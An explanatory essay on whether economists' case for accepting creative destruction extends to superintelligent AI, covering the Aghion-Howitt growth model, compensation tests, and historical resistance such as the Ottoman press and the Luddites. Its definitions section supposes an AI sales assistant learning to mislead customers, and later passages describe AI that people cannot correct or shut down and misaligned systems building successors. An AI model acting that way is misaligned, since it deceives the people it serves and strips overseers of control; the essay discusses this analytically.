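# Does the economic case for accepting disruptive technology extend to superintelligent AI?

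## The argument for accepting disruptive technology, and what superintelligence would be

Creative destruction is the process by which new products and methods displace old ones, destroying some firms and jobs while raising output overall. Economists have a strong general case for accepting it, because societies that allowed it have ended up far richer than societies that blocked it. The question is whether that case extends to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The leading AI companies are now working towards it, and many researchers worry that people could lose control of it.

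Written out as premises and a conclusion, the case looks like this:

1. Past transformative technologies harmed some people and enriched most.
2. Societies that resisted those technologies fell behind.
3. AI is a technology of the same kind.
4. So societies should accept AI and help the people who lose by it.

Peter Howitt, a Canadian economist, made nearly all of this argument in one answer to Stacey in *The interview*, in the alumni magazine of Western University in Ontario. He said that rapid change can't be stopped, and that AI follows the steam engine, electrification and the computer, which each seemed at first to destroy jobs but then made more jobs productive. He also said that society owes income and retraining to the people whose jobs AI does destroy. Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics with Philippe Aghion and Joel Mokyr for work on how innovation drives growth.

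*Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025), by the prize committee of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, gives historical evidence for the first premise. Output per person in England showed no lasting growth between 1300 and 1680, although those centuries brought the printing press and the compound microscope. Since the Industrial Revolution, growth of 1–2% a year has become normal in industrial countries. At 1.5% a year, income per person doubles about every 47 years and grows almost twentyfold in two centuries.

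However, the "most" in that premise includes people who lived at different times. Howitt told Segarra, in *The Creatively-Destructive Path to the Nobel*, that textile machines devalued the skills of hand workers, who simply lost. Everyone has benefited since, but those workers had died long before then, and many of the people who gained were born later.

Economists can draw on Mokyr's work to support the second premise. He documented how interest groups fought new techniques, and he counts Britain's openness to change among the reasons the Industrial Revolution began there.

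The argument depends mostly on the third premise, where "the same kind" is ambiguous. AI is plainly a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for one that many industries can adopt and build on, as they did with steam and electricity. But AI would also have to share whatever features made those earlier technologies good for most people. The word "AI" is ambiguous too, so a writer can defend the premise with evidence about today's chatbots and coding tools and then apply the conclusion to superintelligence, which nobody has yet built. AI may also differ from earlier technologies in scale and speed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement in which sixteen Nobel laureates, along with other economists and AI researchers, warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time.

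In a commentary that interest.co.nz reprinted, Aghion called on Europeans both to embrace creative destruction and to compensate its short-term losers. He favours Danish-style "flexicurity", in which firms can hire and lay off fairly freely while the state covers displaced workers' salaries as they retrain and look for new work. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, interpreted the 2025 prize as a message to European policymakers to accept the creative destruction that growth requires.

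### Schumpeter and his forerunners

*The power of creative destruction* (Aghion, 2025) traces the idea of creative destruction to *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, which the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter published in 1942. Schumpeter called creative destruction the essential fact about capitalism. A firm leads its market until somebody brings out something better, and then it goes out of business. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels had already written in 1848 that the owners of industry could not survive without constantly revolutionising production. In 1913 the German economist Werner Sombart described a new creative spirit rising out of destruction, and gave the example of a timber shortage that drove Europeans to use coal and coke. Marx expected the process to bring capitalism down. Schumpeter also doubted that capitalism would last, though he thought its successes would undermine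 it. The optimistic view, that destruction is a necessary part of getting richer, owes a good deal to later economists, especially Aghion and Howitt, who turned the idea into a mathematical model of growth in 1992.

### The AI terms

Economists who model advanced AI usually write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do roughly the full range of cognitive work people do, including the work of a competent accountant, programmer or laboratory scientist. A superintelligence would do better than the best people in those jobs. It would also be better than the best AI researchers, which is why many forecasters expect AI progress to speed up once AI takes over the research.

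Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. It can arise without malice or consciousness. Developers train systems by rewarding outputs that score well, but those outputs can differ from what the developers wanted. For example, if a company trained an AI sales assistant to maximise completed sales, the assistant might learn to mislead customers.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, redirect or shut down AI systems that matter to their future. Misalignment alone does not cause this, since a company can switch off a misaligned sales assistant. The danger grows when a misaligned system is more capable than the people supervising it, or when people depend on it so heavily that switching it off would do too much harm.

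Neither term has much to do with unemployment. AI could put millions of people out of work while doing exactly what its owners want, and a misaligned system could do great harm in an economy with full employment.

### How soon it might arrive

Forecasts moved sharply in the autumn of 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development a great deal. The post defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep a team of the world's best researchers who had no AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a level close to superintelligence as defined above, will exist before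 2028.

Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. They then ran several simple extrapolations. Most predicted the superhuman researcher would arrive in the second half of 2027, and one predicted mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their more elaborate model that matched the 1.7-fold figure, the median date was February 2027. The dates were later when they also required the runs to match a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May.

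Much therefore depends on one estimate about one company, and METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors. But they had previously expected too little. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4%.

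In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years away, according to the AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). This evidence doesn't make 2027 certain, but a policy that assumes superintelligence is decades away now needs a defence.

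### What the laureates think of AI

Aghion is the most direct of the three. In Brussels on 16 November 2026, he urged the EU to encourage new players in the AI market, loosen its restrictions on state aid and strengthen protections for workers, according to Euronews' *Europe must embrace AI's 'creative destruction', Nobel economist says* (2026). Two months earlier, he and others, including the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager, had proposed that Europe aim for 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one...* (2026).

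His interest in newcomers comes from his theory. The hope of monopoly profits drives people to innovate, and once they have those profits they can use them to keep the next innovator out. He granted in France 24's *Europe’s fight to stay in the AI race* that the timing may be painful, since job destruction may come before job creation. But he told the German broadcaster DW that creative destruction, if well managed, is "an engine of social promotion". *Entre o colapso e a criação* (instHub, 2025), a Portuguese-language newsletter, quotes him telling the BBC that he fears stagnation more than a great financial crash.

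Mokyr worries about institutions. In a November 2026 episode of Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't*, he fears for tolerance of heretical ideas, the ability of newcomers to challenge dominant firms, and the public bodies that decide which claims about the world count as established. He thinks investment in AI looks like a bubble but wants to move faster anyway, because the climate and an ageing population are urgent problems. He called these two problems "existential challenges" in Nobel Prize Outreach's *They showed how new technology can drive sustained growth*, where he also said that politics is at fault if a new technology makes inequality much worse. He is calm about jobs. "Machines don't replace us," he told reporters on the day of the prize, as reported in Khaleej Times' *Job-destroying potential* (2025). He was worried about a shortage of workers instead.

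Mokyr thinks a lot depends on the people who implement and regulate a technology. This is a sensible view of steam engines, electricity and the AI of the mid-2020s, but it assumes that those people keep the power to regulate, which they would lack after losing control of a superintelligent AI.

Howitt shares the optimism but hedges it more. He often points out that 150 years ago half the population of North America had to work on farms, while little more than 1% can now feed everybody, and that no farmer then could have guessed what the other 49% would do. Yet Howitt, who co-developed the theory, conceded to Nobel Prize Outreach that no theorem in economics makes this outcome inevitable, and to Segarra that nothing in the theory guarantees that workers will gain. He knows that his argument about AI generalizes from a handful of earlier technologies.

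The induction also draws on technologies whose effects unfolded slowly. In *What's worrying Canada's Nobel Prize-winning economist* (Carmichael, 2025), Howitt saw no reason to expect AI to differ from its predecessors, and thought decades might pass before anyone knows when the real benefits will come. He accepts that the change is faster this time and that nobody has 150 years to find the new occupations. If Lifland and colleagues are right, people have about one year before AI can do the work of the best AI researchers, and perhaps not much longer before it can do nearly everything else.

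Howitt wants governments to regulate AI. He told Marketplace in *Nobel laureate Peter Howitt on the transformative power of AI* (2025) that developers can develop a technology in ways that destroy jobs or make them more productive, and that people who don't share in the gains will find political ways to block the technology.

instHub also attributes a much starker warning to Howitt, that the AI revolution may escape human control. Its references include an opinion piece in the Brazilian magazine *Revista Fórum*. Howitt's interviews with Stacey, Segarra, Carmichael and Marketplace don't support the attribution. In them he talks about lost jobs, inequality, weak competition and an investment bubble, but never about AI that people cannot shut down. When he told reporters in October 2025 that AI would "have to be regulated", his reason was its potential to replace skilled labour. Unless an interview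 emerges in which he gives the warning, it should not be listed among his views.

### Whether, how fast, and who pays

People who argue about AI often treat three decisions as one: whether to build superintelligence, how fast to go, and who bears the losses. The economic argument answers all three together by concluding that superintelligence should be built at whatever pace the market sets and that the people it displaces should be compensated.

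Whether to build superintelligence, how fast to proceed, and who pays are separate decisions. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher and that a misaligned one would build its own successors. That is a view about pace, and someone who hopes for superintelligence eventually could hold it. Mokyr's wish to move faster is also about pace, though it concerns technology in general. Aghion's flexicurity concerns who pays. Howitt addresses whether to build superintelligence when he says there is no way to stop it, which would mean that nobody has a choice. That is a claim about politics and competition, and two centuries of rising incomes are not evidence for it.

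Each decision also depends on different facts. Whether to build superintelligence depends on how large the gains would be and how likely a permanent catastrophe is. The right pace depends on what people could do with extra time, such as making the systems safer or retraining workers, and on what ill or poor people would lose by waiting. Deciding who should pay involves taxes and ownership, and whether money can compensate for the losses at all.

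A good answer to one may therefore not help with another. Retraining pay would not make a loss of control less likely, nor would a pause for safety research provide an income for a laid-off translator. The second premise, about the societies that fell behind, applies much more to a permanent ban than to a two-year delay, after which people could still collect the gains.

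## How creative destruction makes societies richer, and what it assumes

Steam engines and electricity made most people richer, and whether AI would do the same depends partly on how those technologies did it. The standard account comes from Aghion and Howitt's *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1990), a working paper published in *Econometrica* in 1992. They wanted to explain how an economy can grow steadily while its firms are in constant upheaval. In a typical year more than 10% of American firms enter or leave the market, yet the economy grew at a stable rate for most of the period since the Second World War.

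### From one patent to a growth rate

Take the market for a single product, such as an industrial pump. One firm owns the patent on the best pump and has the market to itself. Other firms spend money on research to find a pump that is better by some fixed proportion. Spending more raises their chance of success but doesn't guarantee it. Eventually one firm succeeds, patents its pump and takes all the customers. The old firm keeps its patent, but its profits fall to zero because nobody wants its pump. The new firm then earns monopoly profits until another firm improves on its pump.

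How much the innovation is worth depends on how long the monopoly lasts. Call the yearly profit π, the interest rate r, and the arrival rate of new innovations λ, so that λ = 0.2 means one innovation every five years on average. The value of the innovation is

V = π / (r + λ)

To see why, suppose an investor buys the firm for V. She wants a return of rV a year, which is what she could get elsewhere. The firm earns her π a year, but each year there is a chance λ that she loses all of V, so her expected return is π − λV. Setting this equal to rV gives the formula. If the profit is $10 million a year and the interest rate is 5%, the innovation is worth $40 million. It would be worth $200 million if nobody could replace the firm.

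Firms enter research until an extra dollar spent on it brings in, on average, a dollar of value. This determines the pace of innovation. If innovations came faster, each successful firm would have less time to collect profits, so research would be less profitable and firms would do less of it. Cheaper research, larger improvements or a bigger market all raise the pace, and a higher interest rate lowers it.

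Every innovation multiplies output by a step size γ, so the average growth rate g is

g = λ × ln γ

where ln is the natural logarithm, which turns repeated multiplication into addition. With one innovation every five years and a step of 10% (γ = 1.1), growth is 0.2 × 0.0953, or about 1.9% a year. Over a century that means about twenty innovations, which together multiply output 6.7 times. It also means about twenty firms that lost their whole business.

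An economy with only one product would grow in sudden jumps. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences built a simple version of the model with many products, each with its own leading firm. The jumps then average out, so growth is smooth even though firms fail all the time.

In the basic model, newcomers make all the innovations because the leading firm has less to gain from research. If the leading firm is worth $40 million and a better pump would be worth $44 million, a newcomer who finds the better pump gains $44 million, while the leader gains only $4 million because the new pump replaces its old business. Real companies do improve their own products, and later versions of the model allow for this.

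The leader does have a strong reason to keep newcomers out. In the example, it would pay up to $160 million for a law banning better pumps, which is the difference in value between a permanent monopoly and one that lasts about five years. A patent can't give the leader this protection because it covers only the pump the leader already makes.

The evidence fits the model fairly well. In American data covering 159 industries from 1988 to 2022, labour productivity grew faster where more firms closed and more jobs disappeared, though this correlation can't show that the closures caused the growth. Studies that the Academy cites attribute about a quarter of productivity growth to firms entering and leaving the market, and the rest to plants that stayed open. Some of the rest is also creative destruction, because existing firms take business from one another, but much of it comes from companies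 getting better at what they already do.

### Why the market can innovate too little or too much

Aghion and Howitt also asked whether the market innovates at the right pace. Economists answer such questions by comparing the market with a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who picks the policy best for everyone. The market's pace differs from the planner's because innovation has externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the one who decides.

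Some of these externalities are benefits. The next innovator starts from the current pump and improves it, so today's improvement lasts forever, but the firm that made it collects profits only until it loses the market. Customers also get some of the value, since a firm can rarely charge each buyer the most they would pay. Both effects lead firms to do too little research. Monopoly pricing reduces research further because buyers purchase fewer pumps than they would at cost, and the smaller market makes innovation less rewarding.

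Most of what the newcomer earns is profit taken from the old firm, an effect economists call business stealing. The newcomer counts all of its earnings as gain, whereas a social planner counts only the improvement over what the old firm offered, so firms do too much research.

Either effect can be larger, as an example shows. Suppose the old pump is worth $100 million a year to its buyers and seller together, after subtracting the cost of making it, and the new pump is worth $110 million. As before, the interest rate is 5% and an innovation comes every five years on average.

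- Society gains $10 million in the first year. Later innovators build on the new pump, so this gain grows by about 2% a year, and in total it is worth 10 / (0.05 − 0.02), or roughly $330 million today.
- If the seller keeps half the value of the pump, the newcomer earns $55 million a year, of which $50 million used to go to the old firm. The innovation is worth 55 / 0.25, or $220 million, to the newcomer. That is less than society gains, so firms do too little research.
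- If the seller keeps 90% of the value, the newcomer earns $99 million a year and the innovation is worth $396 million. That is more than society gains, so firms do too much.

With these numbers, the dividing line is about three quarters of the value. Firms can also overspend by racing for a discovery that only one of them can win. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2025) raised this possibility about the AI boom.

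Even the standard theory, then, doesn't imply that more innovation is always better. The Academy nevertheless judges that the evidence "clearly points to growth being too low" for the economy as a whole, although some industries probably spend too much on research. That is a good general argument for subsidising research. But in this theory, the only harm from excessive innovation is wasted effort. Every innovation is an improvement and injures only the firm it replaces. A government therefore can't use the finding that economies innovate too little to decide whether a particular technology is safe enough to build.

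### How little innovators keep

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) gives the best-known estimate of the share of gains that innovators keep from their inventions, about 2.2% in the United States between 1948 and 2001. The rest went mostly to consumers through lower prices. If innovators had kept most of the gains, creative destruction would mainly have enriched a series of monopolists.

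Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, began with a simple model of prices. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and sells for $10, and somebody finds a way to make it for $6. If the innovator can keep 7% of the saving, the new price is $6.28, and buyers get the other $3.72. Over time rivals copy the method or find a better one, patents run out, and the price falls towards $6.

Nobody records these shares directly, so Nordhaus inferred them from profits. The more of the gains innovators keep, the more profit margins should rise when productivity grows quickly. He tested this with official data on the American economy outside farming, comparing productivity growth with the income of capital owners relative to total costs. He ran eight versions, some with yearly figures and some with ten-year averages. From these he estimated that innovators captured between 5% and 10% of the gains in the first year,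 and he settled on 7%. He then assumed that this share shrinks by 20% a year, based on how quickly companies let their patents lapse. Adding up the gains over time, with future gains discounted, he estimated that innovators keep 2.2% of the total, with a range of 1.3% to 3.3%.

The 20% shrinkage rate is a weak point because Nordhaus could not estimate it from the same data, and a version of the model that followed profits from year to year gave nonsensical results. His estimates of the first-year share depend heavily on this rate, ranging from 1.5% to about 21% across shrinkage rates from 10% to 40%. But a higher first-year share goes with faster shrinkage, so the two largely cancel out, and innovators' extra profits stayed between 0.5% and 0.6% of output on average.

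The figure also counts only profits above a normal return on investment and risk. A company that spends $1 billion on research and earns a normal return adds nothing to the 2.2%, though its shareholders are paid. So the estimate doesn't mean that innovation was nearly worthless to the people who financed it. The estimate is also an average. Drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of the value of their products, while farming became much more productive without making farmers especially profitable. The data stop in 2001, before today's largest technology companies reached their present size.

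Nordhaus used his estimate to question the dot-com boom. The value of American internet and computer companies rose by nearly $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. He calculated that this rise would make sense if the companies' owners could keep 90% of the gains from the new technology, but that it should have been about $410 billion if they could keep only 7% at first. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) explained that investors may have overestimated how much of the value the companies could keep.

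This is strong evidence for the optimistic view of creative destruction, at least for the United States in the second half of the twentieth century. People didn't need to own an innovative company to benefit, because they could buy things more cheaply. Part of the reason is that the old technology limits what an innovator can charge. In the example above, even an innovator who kept the entire saving could not charge more than $10, because buyers could go back to the old product. Buyers would then be no better or worse off than before.

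That protection helps customers but not workers whose wages fall because the new method needs fewer people, and cheaper goods are of little use to someone with no income.

### Whether the winners could compensate the losers

Economists therefore need a way to say that a change is good overall even though it hurts some people. The usual one arose from an argument about the Corn Laws, British tariffs on imported grain that Parliament repealed in 1846. Repeal made bread cheaper and landowners poorer. According to *Welfare Economics*, an encyclopedia entry, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that one could conclude the country had gained on balance only by treating everybody affected as equal in some sense. Lionel Robbins thought that economists had no scientific grounds for this assumption, because nobody can measure one person's satisfaction against another's.

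Nicholas Kaldor proposed a way around this in 1939, and John Hicks developed it the same year. Under their test, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. For example, suppose a new loom saves cloth buyers $10 million a year and costs 100 weavers $50,000 each. The buyers could pay the weavers their $5 million and still have $5 million left, so the loom passes the test.

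It passes the test even if nobody compensates the weavers. According to Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Kaldor regarded actual payment as a political question on which economists as such had little to say. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) admitted that reformers had usually not paid compensation, and that progress had left behind "a roll of victims". He wanted economists to consider each reform together with some scheme of compensation, but he made an exception for inventions. He thought people ought to have allowed for the risk of inventions, and that this was probably a decisive reason not to compensate those who were hurt by them. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) document that the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had taken a stricter view in 1894, when he argued that compensation should count only if somebody actually pays it.

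The test also has a logical flaw. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change can pass it and then reversing that change can pass it too. In his example, the change produces more of one good and less of another. The person who gains from the change could compensate the loser, but after the change, the person who would gain from reversing it could also compensate the loser. Feldman notes that adding up gains and losses in money is safe when relative prices stay the same, but can produce contradictions when they change. The flaw matters little for a new pump, but it could matter a great deal for superintelligence, which would probably change most prices, including wages.

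Another objection is that the test measures gains and losses in money, and rich people can pay more for what they want. Glick and Lozada, economists at the University of Utah, argue that every economic definition of an efficiency improvement favours the wealthy, partly because the results depend on who owned what at the start. Graaff (1989) concluded in *Kaldor on Welfare* that Kaldor's test is best regarded as a test of efficiency, and that seems the right way to use it. A technology that passes has produced enough for everyone to be better off, but whether everyone is better off depends on how the gains are shared.

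### The five assumptions

Creative destruction benefits people under five assumptions. Economists build some of them into the model and take others for granted.

1. Survival of claims: the people who are supposed to gain stay alive and keep their claims on output, whether through wages, property or public benefits.
2. Displaceable winners: somebody else can displace each winner in turn.
3. Other work: displaced workers find other work that people value.
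4. Compensable losses: the losses have a limit, and the gains are large enough to cover them.
5. Reversible mistakes: people notice mistakes and reverse them in time.

The model assumes that people's claims on what the economy produces will survive. In the Academy's version, a single household stands for everybody. It never dies, supplies all the labour and owns every firm, so everything the economy produces must end up with it. In a real economy, people's claims depend on employers who need them, courts that enforce their property rights, and governments that collect taxes and pay pensions. Economists rarely mention the assumption that these claims will survive, because a company that invents a better pump has no power to abolish its customers' property rights or kill them all. Most people's main claim is their wages, so if AI did all the work, they would need to own part of the economy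 or receive support from the state.

The assumption that winners can be displaced appears in both formulas as λ. In the formula for the value of an innovation, λ limits how much a monopoly is worth, and in the formula for growth, it sets the pace at which people get richer. If λ fell to zero, the leading firm would keep its profits forever and growth would stop. The erosion of profits in Nordhaus's estimate also depends on winners being displaceable, since innovators lose their advantage when rivals copy or overtake them.

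The assumption holds only if newcomers can learn from the leader's product and the leader can't stop them from entering the market. These conditions can fail even without advanced AI. The Academy warns that established firms tend to block entry, sometimes with the help of governments. In many rich countries, fewer firms have been starting and closing in recent decades, and productivity growth has slowed. Some economists attribute part of the slowdown to weaker creative destruction. Customers of an entrenched firm can still hope for a new competitor or a change in the law, but neither would help against an AI system that nobody could displace.

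The model assumes that other work is always available, since the number of workers is fixed and all of them are always employed. In the Academy's version, output is proportional to the number of workers multiplied by the average quality of the products they use. Better products make each worker more productive, so wages rise along with quality. None of the innovations can do a worker's job, and without workers the economy would produce nothing. The model therefore can't be used to test whether machines might leave people with nothing useful to do, because its equations rule that out.

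Aghion and Howitt dropped the assumption of full employment in a 1994 article. If it takes time to match people with jobs, faster innovation can raise unemployment, because more workers are between jobs at any moment. In 2016, Aghion and three colleagues compared American metropolitan areas and found that, after controlling for unemployment, people were more satisfied with their lives where more jobs turned over. Where unemployment benefits were more generous, job losses did less harm to people's satisfaction. So disruption seems tolerable, and even welcome, when people can find new work and have an income while they look. Hicks similarly argued that before recommending the closure of surplus firms, an economist should be very sure that the resources would move to more productive uses.

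Compensable losses are easy to miss in the model because they are offset automatically. The worst possible loss is a firm's value falling to zero. The household that owned the old firm also owns the new one, so it gains more than it loses. The Academy calls this "a drastic simplification". Outside the model, the weaver and the person who buys the cloth are different people, so somebody has to tax the buyer to compensate the weaver.

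This assumption requires only that compensation be possible, so all five assumptions could hold while the losers get nothing. For compensation to be possible, money must be able to make up for the losses. A government can replace lost wages and pay for retraining, but it can't compensate people who have died. If a technology killed everybody, there would also be no winners left to pay compensation.

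The model has no equation for the assumption that mistakes are reversible. A research project either fails, and the old product stays in use, or succeeds, and the product gets better. A company can't release something that seems better but turns out to be dangerous, so the model doesn't need a way to correct such mistakes.

Real markets can correct mistakes. If a new pump breaks down too often, customers go back to the old one, whose design still exists. Larger problems take longer to correct. Mokyr has suggested that technological progress may correct itself, because the social and environmental damage it causes leads people to look for new techniques to repair it. The Academy cites this idea but adds that the delays and losses along the way might be substantial.

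Such corrections depend on people seeing the harm while they can still act. They also depend on the other assumptions, because somebody has to survive the mistake and have enough power to fix it. If displaced workers cannot find other work, societies can repair at least some of the harm by paying benefits or creating jobs, even years late, but they could not make such late repairs after losing control of AI.

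## What resisting new technology has cost

The second premise of the economic case is that societies fell behind when they resisted transformative technologies. Historians have found many examples of resistance, but its cost is hard to measure because countries that adopt a technology late are often also poor, badly governed or at war.

### Why people and rulers resist

The loom in the earlier example saves cloth buyers $10 million a year and costs 100 weavers $50,000 each. If there are a million buyers, each saves $10 a year. Hardly anyone would join a campaign over $10, and most of the people who will gain don't know it yet. Some have not been born. But a weaver who stands to lose $50,000 has good reason to organise, and she probably knows many of the other 99.

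Mokyr found this pattern across centuries of European history, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists some of his cases. In 1397, Cologne banned its tailors from using machines that pressed pinheads. In 1561, Nuremberg's city council, influenced by a guild that feared competition, acted against a coppersmith who had improved the lathe. In 1579, Danzig's council reportedly had the inventor of a ribbon loom secretly drowned. Experts also resist ideas that threaten their reputation. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis told doctors in Vienna that they were infecting their own patients. Many took this as an insult, and he left the city in disgrace.

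Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of technology policy, argued in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) that people fear loss more than novelty, and that they resist a technology most when they expect the losses soon and the benefits much later. In one of his examples, American dairy farmers persuaded Congress to tax margarine in 1886.

Mokyr credits the British Parliament with overcoming much of this resistance. Interest groups could bargain there, so the winners sometimes compensated the losers. Parliament could also overrule groups that wanted to block a useful invention. But it represented only the top layer of society, and few weavers could vote.

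In 2006, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson described a "political replacement effect", in which an elite may block a new technology, even one that would make the country richer, because it could weaken the advantages that keep the elite in power. They expected this mainly where an elite faces little competition but fears that change would bring more. Blocking technology is riskier for an elite with strong rivals, because it could fall behind them, and unnecessary for one whose power is completely secure.

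Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) presented a simple model of a similar idea in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*. A ruler's revenue is the country's surplus multiplied by the share he can collect, which depends on how far people accept his right to rule. Suppose the surplus is 100 and he collects 20%, or 20. If a new technology would raise the surplus to 120 but weaken his authority so that he could collect only 15%, his revenue would fall to 18, and he would do better to block it. In general, he allows more uses of a technology as long as each one raises the surplus by a larger percentage than it lowers his share, so he may permit some uses and forbid others. He will also welcome a technology such as gunpowder, which strengthens the army that keeps him in power.

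### The price of adopting late

Two hundred years ago, Western countries were on average 90% richer than the rest of the world, according to *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence* (Comin, 2016). The gap is far larger now. Over the past two centuries, countries have adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, and differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

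A country that copied every technology exactly 45 years after the leading country would grow as fast as the leader but remain poorer. If both grew at 1.5% a year, the leader would be almost twice as rich. With a lag of two years, the leader would be only 3% richer.

Newer technologies reach poor countries much sooner than older ones did, but poor countries use them less than rich countries do. A country may have had computers for decades while few of its firms use them. Comin and Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that adoption lags in rich and poor countries have converged while rates of use have diverged. In their model, these changes account for 80% of the widening of the income gap since 1820.

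These figures show that late or limited use of technology goes with very large losses of income, but they don't show how much of the loss comes from people blocking it. A village may lack electricity because nobody can pay for the power lines, and Comin thinks poor countries mainly need the right kinds of knowledge to make good use of imported technology. Causation may also run the other way, since richer countries can afford to adopt technology earlier.

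### The Ottoman press

The most famous case of a society blocking a technology is the Ottoman Empire, which took nearly three centuries to adopt the printing press for books in its main language, Ottoman Turkish. Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Germany by about 1450. İbrahim Müteferrika published his first book in Istanbul in 1729, in Ottoman Turkish, which was written in Arabic script. Printing grew slowly after that. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, counts 24 books printed in Istanbul between 1727 and 1800, with about 13,000 copies in total. By 1500, European printers had already produced some 30,000 titles in 15–20 million copies.

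Nobody has found either of the decrees in the usual explanation, which is that the Ottoman Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 on pain of death and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. The historian Kathryn Schwartz traced the claim to André Thevet, an unreliable French traveller who made it in 1584 without evidence (Blair 2023). She found that only two of the four decrees cited in the literature existed, and neither banned printing. Murad III's decree of 1588 protected merchants who sold Arabic books printed in Europe, and Ahmed III's decree of 1727 authorised Müteferrika's press. Schwartz argued that the story grew out of early modern European scholars' belief that the Ottomans were inadequate (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, 2023).

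The Ottoman authorities may have restricted printing in Arabic type without formally banning it. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, also finds no archival evidence of the early decrees, but cites a French naturalist who visited Istanbul in the 1540s and reported that Jewish printers there were not allowed to use Arabic type. In 1634 a Jewish book collector wrote that nobody printed in Arabic type "because the Turks do not want it".

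Coşgel and colleagues accept that the decree of 1485 may be a myth, but they think the sultans did restrict printing and that their model explains why. Religious scholars taught mostly by word of mouth and told people that the sultan had a right to rule and collect taxes. Cheap books would have let people learn without those scholars, which would have weakened the sultan's authority. This would explain why Jews could print in Hebrew from 1493 and Armenians in their own alphabet from the 1560s, since neither threatened the Muslim scholars. It would also explain why the same government quickly adopted firearms.

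Other evidence suggests that demand for printed books was weak. When the Medici press in Rome printed Arabic editions of Avicenna, Euclid and a work of geography in the 1590s, thousands of copies remained unsold. A French scholar who stayed in Istanbul in the 1670s saw a bookseller fail to sell the printed Avicenna while selling handwritten copies at a much higher price. European printers made many errors in Arabic, which put readers off. Not all religious scholars opposed printing, either. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran 2023) documents that three judges checked Müteferrika's books for mistakes and that scholars later ran the press.

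Some Ottoman restriction on Arabic type probably existed, and weak demand probably added to the delay in printing. Printing didn't take off for decades after the sultan partly lifted the restriction, which suggests that it may not have been the only obstacle. But the religious ruling that approved Müteferrika's press excluded books on Islamic law, theology, the sayings of the Prophet and the interpretation of the Quran. Religious books would probably have sold best, as they did in Europe, so slow sales of dictionaries and histories are weak evidence of what a free press would have sold.

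The cost of the delay is even less certain. *Ottoman Governance and Development*, a post on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet, compares the parts of Romania that had been under Ottoman and Habsburg rule. In the 1860s illiteracy was about 20 percentage points higher on the Ottoman side. The gap fell to about 11 points by 1880 and had practically disappeared by 2002. The post attributes much of the gap to the late arrival of printing. But the two empires also had different schools, taxes and laws, and a restriction on Arabic type would not have stopped anyone from printing in Romanian, which was not written in Arabic script.

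The Ottomans may well have lost a great deal by delaying the adoption of printing, because books help to spread so much other knowledge, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Law & Liberty's *The Promise of AI* cites the delay as a warning against a six-month pause in AI development, but a delay of nearly 280 years is poor evidence about the effects of a six-month one.

### The Luddites and British wages

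The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. They worked with machines every day, though people now use their name for anyone who dislikes technology. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), the journalist Brian Merchant explains that stocking makers objected to "wide frames", which let less skilled workers quickly make cloth and stitch it into cheap stockings that soon fell apart. They also objected to factory owners who ignored laws requiring seven-year apprenticeships. Parliament sided with the owners, making frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812 and repealing the apprenticeship rules in 1814.

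Because the Luddites lost, their case says little about the cost of blocking technology. It says more about what happens to workers when a society accepts it. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared output per worker with real wages, meaning wages adjusted for the cost of living:

| Period in Britain | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
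| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

The worst years were 1800 to 1830, when the famous inventions of the Industrial Revolution came into use. Output per worker grew by 0.63% a year, but real wages did not grow. Someone who started work in 1800 could have spent most of a working life without seeing the average wage rise. Workers in trades that machines took over, such as handloom weaving, did much worse than the average.

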